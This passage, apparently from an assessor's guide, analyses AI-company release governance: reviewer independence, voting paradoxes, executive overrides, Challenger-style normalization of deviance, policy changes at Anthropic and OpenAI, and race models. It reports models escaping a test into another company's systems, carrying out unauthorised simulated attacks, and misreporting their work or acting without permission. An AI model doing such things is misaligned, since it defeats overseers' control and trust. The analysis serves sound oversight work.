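The low figure for unanimity depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If all three instead follow the conclusion of the same test report, and the testing wrongly passes 20 per cent of unsafe models, then 20 per cent will be approved whether the rule is unanimity, a majority or a single approval. Under unanimity, that is 25 times the rate for independent reviewers, even though the approval form still has three signatures.

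Even partial dependence weakens a unanimity rule a lot. If the reviewers rely on the shared report for half of the models and judge the rest independently, unanimity lets through 10.4 per cent of unsafe models, the same share as a majority vote among fully independent reviewers.

An assessor can look for this problem by counting disagreements. Three independent reviewers who are each 80 per cent accurate would be unanimous on only 52 per cent of models, and they would agree on twenty models in a row about two times in a million. Even reviewers who were 95 per cent accurate would do so only about 5 per cent of the time. A long run of unanimous approvals therefore suggests that the reviewers share a source, or that they adjust their answers to match.

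The remedy is to give reviewers different evidence, because another sign-off based on the same report adds very little information. One reviewer could run her own tests, another could study the logs from internal use, and a third could try to break the safeguards.

### When the checklist and the vote disagree

Reviewers can also reach different results from the same opinions, depending on what they vote on. Suppose a company's rules allow a release only if the tests were valid and the safeguards work. Three reviewers judge as follows:

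| Reviewer | Were the tests valid? | Do the safeguards work? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company decides each item on a checklist by majority vote, the model passes both requirements and is released. If it instead asks the reviewers whether to release the model, they vote two to one against it. Each reviewer has reasoned correctly from their own views, but the majority's answers contradict one another.

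In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had found it in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. Majority votes on those two questions can make the defendant liable even when most of the judges would vote against liability.

List and Pettit prove that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. No method can always give a group a complete and consistent set of judgements if it accepts any rational combination of individual views, counts every member equally and treats every question the same way. A company has to give up one of these conditions. It can decide by the checklist and ignore the vote on release, or decide by the vote and be unable to name the requirement the model failed. It can also let one person decide, which avoids the contradiction but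 makes the other reviewers advisers.

For a release gate, the checklist is the more permissive of the two methods. Anyone who favours release must think the model meets every requirement, so whenever a majority favours release, the checklist will pass too. But the checklist can also pass when no majority favours release.

Majority votes on separate questions can support a decision that every voter opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the purchase even though two of them accept each condition. A release checklist with three requirements, each decided by majority vote, could likewise approve a model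 that every reviewer wants to hold back.

A company can remove the conflict by requiring every reviewer to accept every item, because reviewers who all do so must all favour release. They will often fail to agree on some item, but the company can treat that as a refusal. If it prefers majority voting, it should choose between the checklist and the vote before anyone knows the answers, because whoever chooses afterwards is choosing the result. An assessor needs each reviewer's answer to each question as well as their overall view, because a form that records only "both requirements met" hides the disagreement.

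### Agreeing to something nobody wants

In both of the previous problems, the reviewers gave their honest opinions. *The Abilene Paradox* (Harvey, 1988) describes a group that makes a bad decision because its members don't say what they think. On a July afternoon in Coleman, Texas, Harvey's father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. It was 104 degrees Fahrenheit and the car had no air conditioning, but everyone agreed to go. After they got home, all four said they had wanted to stay, including the father-in-law, who had suggested the trip only because he thought the others might be bored.

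Harvey found the same thing at a small industrial company that he calls Ozyx. The president, the vice-president for research and the research manager each told a consultant privately that an expensive project would fail and might ruin the company, but none had told the others. The president feared that his vice-president would resign, the vice-president feared being fired, and the research manager wrote ambiguous progress reports because his superiors seemed so committed. At the budget meeting, they praised the project and voted unanimously to continue it for another year. The company later missed a payroll and lost its best technical staff.

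The managers at Ozyx understood that the project was failing, unlike people in collective denial or groupthink. But they did not know what their colleagues really thought, as yes men do. An anonymous vote before the meeting would have revealed that they agreed, without requiring any of them to be brave. Among people in denial, such a vote would only confirm that they were confident.

Harvey accepts that the research manager might have lost his job for speaking up, but he thinks people too rarely ask how likely such an outcome is. His evidence is a few stories, so it can't show how common the pattern is. He also applies the idea to the Watergate burglary, citing testimony that the officials who heard the plan were appalled by it, but he admits that he didn't know what they had said in private.

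To check for this at an AI company, an assessor can ask the reviewers to record a private opinion the day before they meet. If five people write "wait" and then approve the release, something in the meeting changed their answers. It may have been new evidence, which the minutes should mention. Jacob Coxon's claim that senior people at AI companies express fear privately fits only the first half of Harvey's pattern, because those people may know that their colleagues are afraid too.

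### Who can refuse

These voting rules matter only if the reviewers' votes are binding. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to the chief executive, so the formal rule requires a single approval.

Even rare overrides can undo a strict rule. Suppose all three reviewers must approve a model, but an executive releases one in ten of the models they refuse, with no better information than the reviewers had. The share of unsafe models that are released rises from 0.8 per cent to about 10.7 per cent. An executive who overrules the reviewers only when they have made a clear mistake would do much less harm, so the assessor should count the overrides and read the reasons for each.

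A person has a veto if the release cannot go ahead without their consent. The veto is weaker if the chief executive can dismiss its holder or decide that a particular release doesn't need approval. The history of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how the latter can happen.

OpenAI shared a release review board with Microsoft, its largest investor. In a 2023 account of its safety practices, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the processes for this joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. When a model crossed certain capability thresholds, the board was to review it before its first release or its use in a product. Microsoft said they had applied this review to several models, including GPT-4.

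But some users had access to a version of the model earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes evidence that Microsoft was testing its Bing chatbot on the public in India in November 2022, and that the chatbot already had the problems that caused an uproar after its wider launch in February 2023. In June 2024 The New York Times reported Daniel Kokotajlo's account that Microsoft had run tests in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that those tests had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that some had included results from an early version of the model before the board reviewed them. It said the board had approved them afterwards.

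The better-supported complaint is therefore that Microsoft exposed some of the public to an early version of GPT-4 before its safety review. Saying that GPT-4 had no review would be too strong. When a company calls a deployment a test, a review required for releases may not apply, even though the people using the model face the same risks.

*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about a later model in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

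Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. The lawyer asked an expert witness to assume that the allegation was true, and the witness said that a board could not accept such conduct. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk planned to appeal. Musk's case was about OpenAI's change into a profit-making company, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati's account is right.

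If her account is right, the person who wanted the release also delivered the news that it needed no approval. A company can prevent this by having its lawyers send any exemption directly to the safety board in writing. An assessor can then use the server logs to list every version of a model that people outside the company have used, and look for an approval or exemption dated before that use began.

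### Decisions that never reach the gate

A model reaches the release gate only after the company has trained it, tested it and perhaps let hundreds of employees use it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Even the strictest rules for public release could not have prevented that.

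Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants development to be safe both internally and after release, but that it has an "extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A higher bar for release makes sense for dangers that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but less so for a model that may escape from its test environment, because that danger begins when the model first runs.

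Companies can put gates at these earlier points. Before a large training run, named people could approve a plan that lists the results that would stop the run. Before internal deployment, they could decide which company systems the model may access. Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. This shows that the company can stop training, but it did so after its agents had exceeded their instructions, whereas a gate would have required approval beforehand.

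The assessor should ask who could have refused at each of these points and whether anyone ever has. If, for training, that person is whoever approves the budget, the company probably based the decision on cost and expected performance.

### What a launch date does to the question

Without a fixed date, reviewers ask whether they know enough to release a model. Once the company has announced a launch, they naturally start to ask whether they have a good enough reason to cancel it. Unfinished tests would have delayed the model before the announcement, but now it is released because the reviewers haven't found such a reason. Engineers faced a similar reversal at the meeting before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986.

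OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. They had about a week to do the tests. One of the paper's unnamed sources said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said they had been sufficient, though the company was rethinking how it did them.

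The process was poor, even though nobody has shown that those tests missed a catastrophic danger. If the tests had needed a second week, the testers would have had to ask executives to move a public event.

The best evidence on testing time in 2025 came from the Financial Times, which reported in April that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the process. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, a 2025 model, had less than a week. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, said publicly that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

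Those weeks matter because a short round of testing can easily miss a serious flaw. Suppose a flaw has a 5 per cent chance of turning up on each day of testing. A week of tests will find it about 30 per cent of the time, and 60 days of tests about 95 per cent. If one model in five has such a flaw, a clean result after a week lowers the chance that a model has it from 20 per cent to about 15 per cent, while a clean result after 60 days lowers it to about 1 per cent.

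OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That could be a good answer, because if automation raised the chance of finding the flaw to 50 per cent a day, a week of testing would find it 99 per cent of the time. But automated tests mostly check for problems that someone has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester was describing abilities that people discovered during testing. The company could support its claim by planting known flaws in a model and measuring how quickly each method finds them.

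Public evidence for 2026 is less direct. On 28 September, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The publication date doesn't show when OpenAI learned of the results. An assessor should ask, because findings that arrive after a release cannot affect the decision to release.

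The assessor should also find out which version of the model the testers examined. Engineers often keep adjusting a model during testing, so a month of tests may provide little evidence about a version finished the day before launch.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced on the same day, 28 September, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's original report.

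GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users honestly what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before going ahead with work. It sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain told reporters that keeping a model within its authority had to be traded off against stopping it from being lazy when a task became difficult. The new model had improved on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" on the rest.

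This is good evidence that OpenAI's gate can stop a capable model shortly before launch. It also fits the promise OpenAI made after the sycophancy episode to block launches over deception. It doesn't show whether the company would hold back a model that scored well but made testers uneasy, because this model's safety scores had worsened.

The refusal had commercial disadvantages for OpenAI. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Other facts reduced these disadvantages. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month and had added two more models to the range a week before. It plans to build future versions on the same base model, so it kept most of the value of its spending on training. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due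 to meet President Trump, when a company might welcome a reputation for caution. Jackson expects some people to call the decision a publicity stunt, but points out that talk of safety problems had recently worried investors.

Outsiders know much less about how OpenAI reached the decision. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse. The Associated Press says that researchers had voiced concerns, which suggests that their warnings reached the decision-makers. The public accounts don't show who made the final decision, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the people reviewing the release had independent evidence. Jain explained the decision, but that doesn't prove that Jain could have made it against Altman's wishes. We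 can learn little from a refusal the chief executive supports about what happens when he wants to go ahead.

Some outside scientists raised the same issue. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the refusal but said people need independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with withholding the model but said the published information does not show how likely it was to cause harm.

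OpenAI could answer many of these questions with a few dated documents: the test results, each reviewer's opinion, and the standard that the model failed to meet. The date on the standard matters most, because executives who set it after seeing the results can set a lower one next time. If OpenAI wrote it down before the tests, the next model will have to meet it too, unless someone openly changes it.

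## Comparing each release with the standard set before

A company can lower its safety standard a long way through a series of small cuts. Suppose it tests each new model for 30 days. One team is short of time and stops after 27 days, nothing goes wrong, and the next team treats 27 days as the standard. If each team cuts 10% from the previous figure, about ten days of testing remain after ten cuts. No team cut more than three days, and each could truthfully say that the last model had been fine.

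The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. She developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed all seven people on board. NASA later came to accept falling foam in much the same way, before it lost Columbia. An assessor can detect the process by putting past decisions in one table and comparing each with both the original standard and the decision before it.

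### The O-ring record

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in sections. A pair of rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between sections to keep burning gas from escaping. The second ring was a backup, and the design allowed for no damage to either.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The joint opened slightly under pressure in a test | Kept the design, although some of its engineers proposed changes |
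| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a ring on the second flight | Continued flying |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not seal if the first failed | Recorded that the joint had no reliable backup, then waived the requirement for one |
| August 1984 | Soot had passed the first ring | Judged the erosion too small to stop the ring from sealing |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in both boosters after the coldest launch so far | Accepted the risk for the next flight |
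| April 1985 | Both rings in one joint had eroded | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

Each decision looks defensible when compared with the one before it. On the January 1985 shuttle flight, gas eroded the worst-damaged ring a third of the way to its centre. In tests, a ring failed only when engineers cut all the way to the centre, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He argued that a bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, even if the bridge is still standing.

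Between the first row and the last, NASA went from requiring that the joint suffer no damage to accepting that hot gas could reach the backup ring. Probably no one would have approved that change in one step.

In a July 1985 memo, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol ordered redesigned casings that month but planned to use the old ones until the new ones were ready.

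### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected 26 °F at the planned launch time. On earlier flights, the rings had never been colder than 53 °F. Because cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal, Thiokol's engineers recommended in a conference call against launching below 53 °F.

The engineers' evidence was weak because, although the coldest flight had leaked the most soot, a flight at 75 °F had leaked too. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, challenged their recommendation and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for a few minutes. One of them told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and four managers then decided without the engineers. They told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that the launch could go ahead. When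 NASA asked whether anyone objected, no one did.

A contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove it was not. Whoever has the burden of proof loses when the data are inconclusive, so this reversal probably decided the outcome.

The engineers had stronger evidence than they showed. They concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which included both warm and cold launches. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, later compared these with the undamaged flights, which anybody with the flight records could have done in an afternoon. All four flights with rings at 63 °F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. If damage had occurred on seven of the 24 flights at random, the chance that these would include the four coldest would be less than 0.5 per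 cent.

### Breaking the rules or following them

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It found that NASA's most senior launch officials did not know about the constraint or the six waivers, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly was harsher, calling the managers' private discussion an "unethical decision-making forum" and blaming "intense customer intimidation".

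Vaughan went through the same records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and concluded instead that people caused the disaster by conforming to accepted rules. NASA's rules allowed waivers. Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage, declared the risk acceptable and wrote down why, as the rules required. Thiokol's own engineers had helped make the case for earlier flights. Even when Mulloy demanded firm numbers, he was doing what managers in NASA's culture were expected to do.

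Her account explains the years of waivers better, because managers who wanted to hide a danger would hardly have documented it so thoroughly. It explains the final evening less well. Historians have noted that NASA had never before launched after a major contractor explicitly advised against it, and that officials sharply questioned the advice to wait but accepted the contractor's reversal at once. Customer pressure on the contractor explains this better than routine does.

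If Vaughan is even partly right, an audit that only checks whether staff followed the rules will miss this fault, because most of the O-ring decisions would have passed such an audit.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

The space shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before the loss of Challenger. If each flight had the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights was (1 − *p*)²⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 12 per cent. The record therefore showed, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 12 per cent, or one flight in eight.

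Feynman found that estimates inside NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ran from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. The flight record was almost no help in choosing between these estimates, because 24 safe flights in a row had a 79 per cent chance of happening if the engineers were right and were almost certain if the managers were. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to show from the record alone that the rate was below 1 in 100. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and lost two crews, a rate of about 1 in 68.

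An AI company that has released 20 models without a catastrophe can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above about 14 per cent per release. This calculation assumes the models were equally dangerous. Newer models can usually do more, so a clean record with weaker models is little evidence that the next one is safe.

Near misses are more informative than disasters because they are more common. NASA had no disasters to study in 24 flights, but seven of those flights had damaged O-rings. An assessor should ask for a list of near misses, such as the signals that OpenAI missed in 2026, and check whether the company tightened anything after each one.

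### Why margins keep shrinking

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third takes the work outside safe operation. Managers cut costs, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to push it towards the safety boundary, which is much harder to see than the limits of a budget or a working day.

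Extra layers of protection can make that edge harder to see. If a company has internal tests, outside tests and monitoring after release, a team that skips one of them will usually notice no difference, because the other two still work. Another team may be cutting back a different layer at the same time. Eventually the layers are weak enough that a routine mistake can cause an accident.

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could hold back these pressures for long. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to recognise it. An AI company could do this by recording how close each model came to failing its tests, not just whether it passed.

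William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argue in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988) that success erodes safety margins. Engineers like generous margins, but managers have learned to remove waste, and each success makes a margin look more like waste. So the organisation trims it and tries again. Suppose a company cuts its margin before each of four releases, raising the chance of disaster to 1, 2, 4 and then 8 per cent. It would have an 86 per cent chance of getting through all four without a disaster. If it did, it would consider a fifth cut with four successes to support it.

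These theories explain accidents better than they predict them, because nobody knows where the limit of safe operation is until somebody crosses it. Some cuts are also harmless, such as replacing a test with a shorter one that catches as many planted flaws.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Safety frameworks are easy to compare over time because companies publish them with version numbers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company believed these safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. The policy put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead, because the company would act as though a model had crossed a danger threshold unless tests showed it was far enough below.

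Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It changed the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following them alone. It also changed the company's own plans into public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, but only when it has a significant lead or has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, the company has to explain in a Risk Report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

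Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the new policy abandons many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

Other parts became stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the reports must cover internal models that pose significant extra risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

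The longer history, from the policy's own change log and Anthropic's online record of updates (2026), looks like this:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months, where the limit had been three | A short interval led to rushed tests | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance, but a new threshold for weapons work | Thresholds do not come in neat groups | Mixed |
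| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the risk hardly changes | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, but must publish regular Risk Reports | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust may request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the record of updates | Tighter |

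The timing of two of these changes deserves a closer look. Anthropic adopted the six-month interval after finishing a round of tests three days late. The company disclosed the delay itself and thought it had produced better tests. It added the exception for insiders in the same month that it first had to apply that security standard. Either change may have been right, but an assessor should ask whether the company could have met the old wording.

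### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's rules also depend on what other companies do. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with "High" capabilities, such as the ability to give novices meaningful help with known biological weapons. At the "Critical" level, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

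When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism. The short version of that criticism omits the conditions OpenAI attached: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

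Public admission is the most useful condition, because outsiders can check it. The condition about overall risk could let small increases add up. Someone might reasonably say that a 5 per cent rise in risk is not meaningful, but ten such rises in a row would increase the risk by 63 per cent. OpenAI could prevent this by measuring every adjustment against the April 2025 rules.

The assessor also needs to know which document applies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European Union's AI Act, notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

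### Why a promise can be worth making and then worth dropping

Suppose a company promises to stop development if its models become too dangerous. The promise wins the trust of recruits, customers and regulators, which is worth $2 billion to the company. The company sees a 10 per cent chance of ever having to stop, which would cost it $10 billion. The expected cost is therefore $1 billion, less than the trust is worth, so making the promise is in the company's interest even if it intends to keep it.

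Suppose the danger arrives after the company has already gained its $2 billion. Stopping would cost $10 billion, while breaking the promise would cost perhaps $4 billion in lost trust, so the company is better off breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency. Outsiders who can do the same arithmetic should discount the promise from the start, unless something makes breaking it cost more than $10 billion.

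When it made the promise, a company may also have expected its rivals to copy its rules or governments to turn them into law. If neither happens, stopping alone may bring less safety than the company hoped.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives a version of this second explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026. He notes that companies introduced these policies when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak. He says the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards and to give regulators something to copy, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He adds that Anthropic always kept the right to revise its policy if other developers did not make similar commitments.

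Many people had understood the policy differently. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

### Did a strict rule distort the tests?

One argument for dropping the rule, summarised in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is that it discouraged Anthropic from honestly declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

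Karnofsky writes of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not claim that staff understated what their models could do, and he says he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. His post is good evidence of the pressure, since a company's adviser gains little by admitting it. It is weaker evidence that nobody gave in, because he was close to the decisions and people are poor judges of their own bias.

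The pressure came when the tests left more room for judgement. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. But crossing a higher threshold could have forced a pause, and deciding whether a model had crossed it would have required similar judgements.

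The company could have relieved this pressure without dropping the penalty, by keeping the rule and letting someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the line. NASA's managers were similarly tempted to call damage acceptable, but few people would conclude that NASA should have had no rule about damaged seals.

### Telling learning from drift

The companies reasonably argue that rules should change with the evidence. Nobody writing in 2023 could know which safeguards would matter most in 2026. Karnofsky thinks the old policy helped make Anthropic's models much harder to trick into assisting with chemical and biological weapons, but may have drawn effort away from ordinary security work. He warns that staff will follow only the letter of a rule they find unreasonable. He also argues that Anthropic could be unable either to show that a risk is low or to convince others that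 it is high. The company added stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

To tell learning from drift, the assessor can give a qualified person the original rule, the current one, and the evidence about how dangerous the models are. This person should not have seen the versions in between, or know about deadlines or the cost of complying. If they would approve the whole change at once, the company has probably learned something. If they would approve it only as a series of small steps, or only after learning what the old rule would have cost, it probably hasn't. NASA's acceptance of eroded O-rings would fail this test, because the main new evidence for it was that earlier flights had returned safely.

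The direction of a company's rule changes also helps in judging its decision process. A company that is learning should tighten some rules, because evidence should sometimes show that a danger is worse than expected. A company that began with deliberately cautious rules might reasonably loosen most of them, but it should have written down at the start what evidence would justify doing so.

Anthropic's version 3.0 is a mixed case. The company announced the change, explained it and tightened some rules, which differs sharply from the quiet acceptance Vaughan described. But its main reasons for dropping the promise concerned rivals and the burden of keeping it, not a finding that the models were less dangerous. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the next level of safeguards in time without drastically slowing development, possibly for years. He had been pushing for the rewrite since February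 2025, three months before Anthropic published version 2.2 and described its required safeguards as achievable. Others at the company may have disagreed with him, so this discrepancy does not prove that anyone was dishonest. An assessor should ask for evidence of what the board knew in May 2025.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic also says it will try to avoid making its safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. An assessor can easily check this by listing each goal that Anthropic missed and seeing what replaced it. The policy has changed quickly since then, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026, so an assessor should keep a copy of every version.

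## Working out what rivals do to the decision

One of Anthropic's main reasons for dropping its promise to stop was that careless rivals would carry on even if it stopped. Executives often argue this way, and they may be right. A company can pay its staff sensibly, hear every warning and keep to its own standards, and still choose too little safety because of what it expects its rivals to do.

### Two games with different remedies

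Suppose companies A and B each have a new model ready. Each can wait for the last safety tests or rush the release. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first. (The figures are invented.)

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B waits, A earns $8 billion by rushing and $6 billion by waiting. If B rushes, A earns $3 billion by rushing and $1 billion by waiting. Rushing earns A $2 billion more whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies rush and earn $3 billion each, although each would have earned $6 billion if both had waited.

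Now suppose a rushed release by one or both companies creates a 10 per cent chance of an accident. The accident would cost each company $40 billion, whichever caused it, because frightened customers would leave both. Each company's expected profit then falls by $4 billion if one or both rush.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | −3, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, −3 | −1, −1 |

A now does best to wait if B waits, and to rush if B rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. With these figures, A should wait if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to wait.

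In the prisoner's dilemma, A would rush even if it were certain that B would wait, so better information about B doesn't help. Somebody has to make rushing cost A at least $2 billion more, for example with a fine or an enforceable contract. In the stag hunt, A only needs good reason to believe that B will wait. B's promise to wait is not quite enough, because B would want A to wait even if B planned to rush. A report from an outside inspector might be enough.

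Companies that release models year after year may escape the prisoner's dilemma without a fine. If B would respond to one rushed release by rushing all its later ones, A would gain $2 billion once and then lose $3 billion on every later release. This threat deters A only if B can see what A did and both expect to keep competing for some time.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to the leading AI companies. A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, disputes that reading and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In the example, if the chance of the $40 billion accident is below 5 per cent, rushing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Above 5 per cent, the game is a stag hunt. So two executives can disagree about whether cooperation is possible simply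 because they disagree about how dangerous the models are.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

A race model is a mathematical model of developers who trade safety against the chance of being first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential example, describes *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

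A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because a team gets *s* on average if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if a rival with the same safety level wins. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it costs ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

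*s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

Safety therefore falls when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It rises with µ, because when teams differ widely in capability, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

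| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
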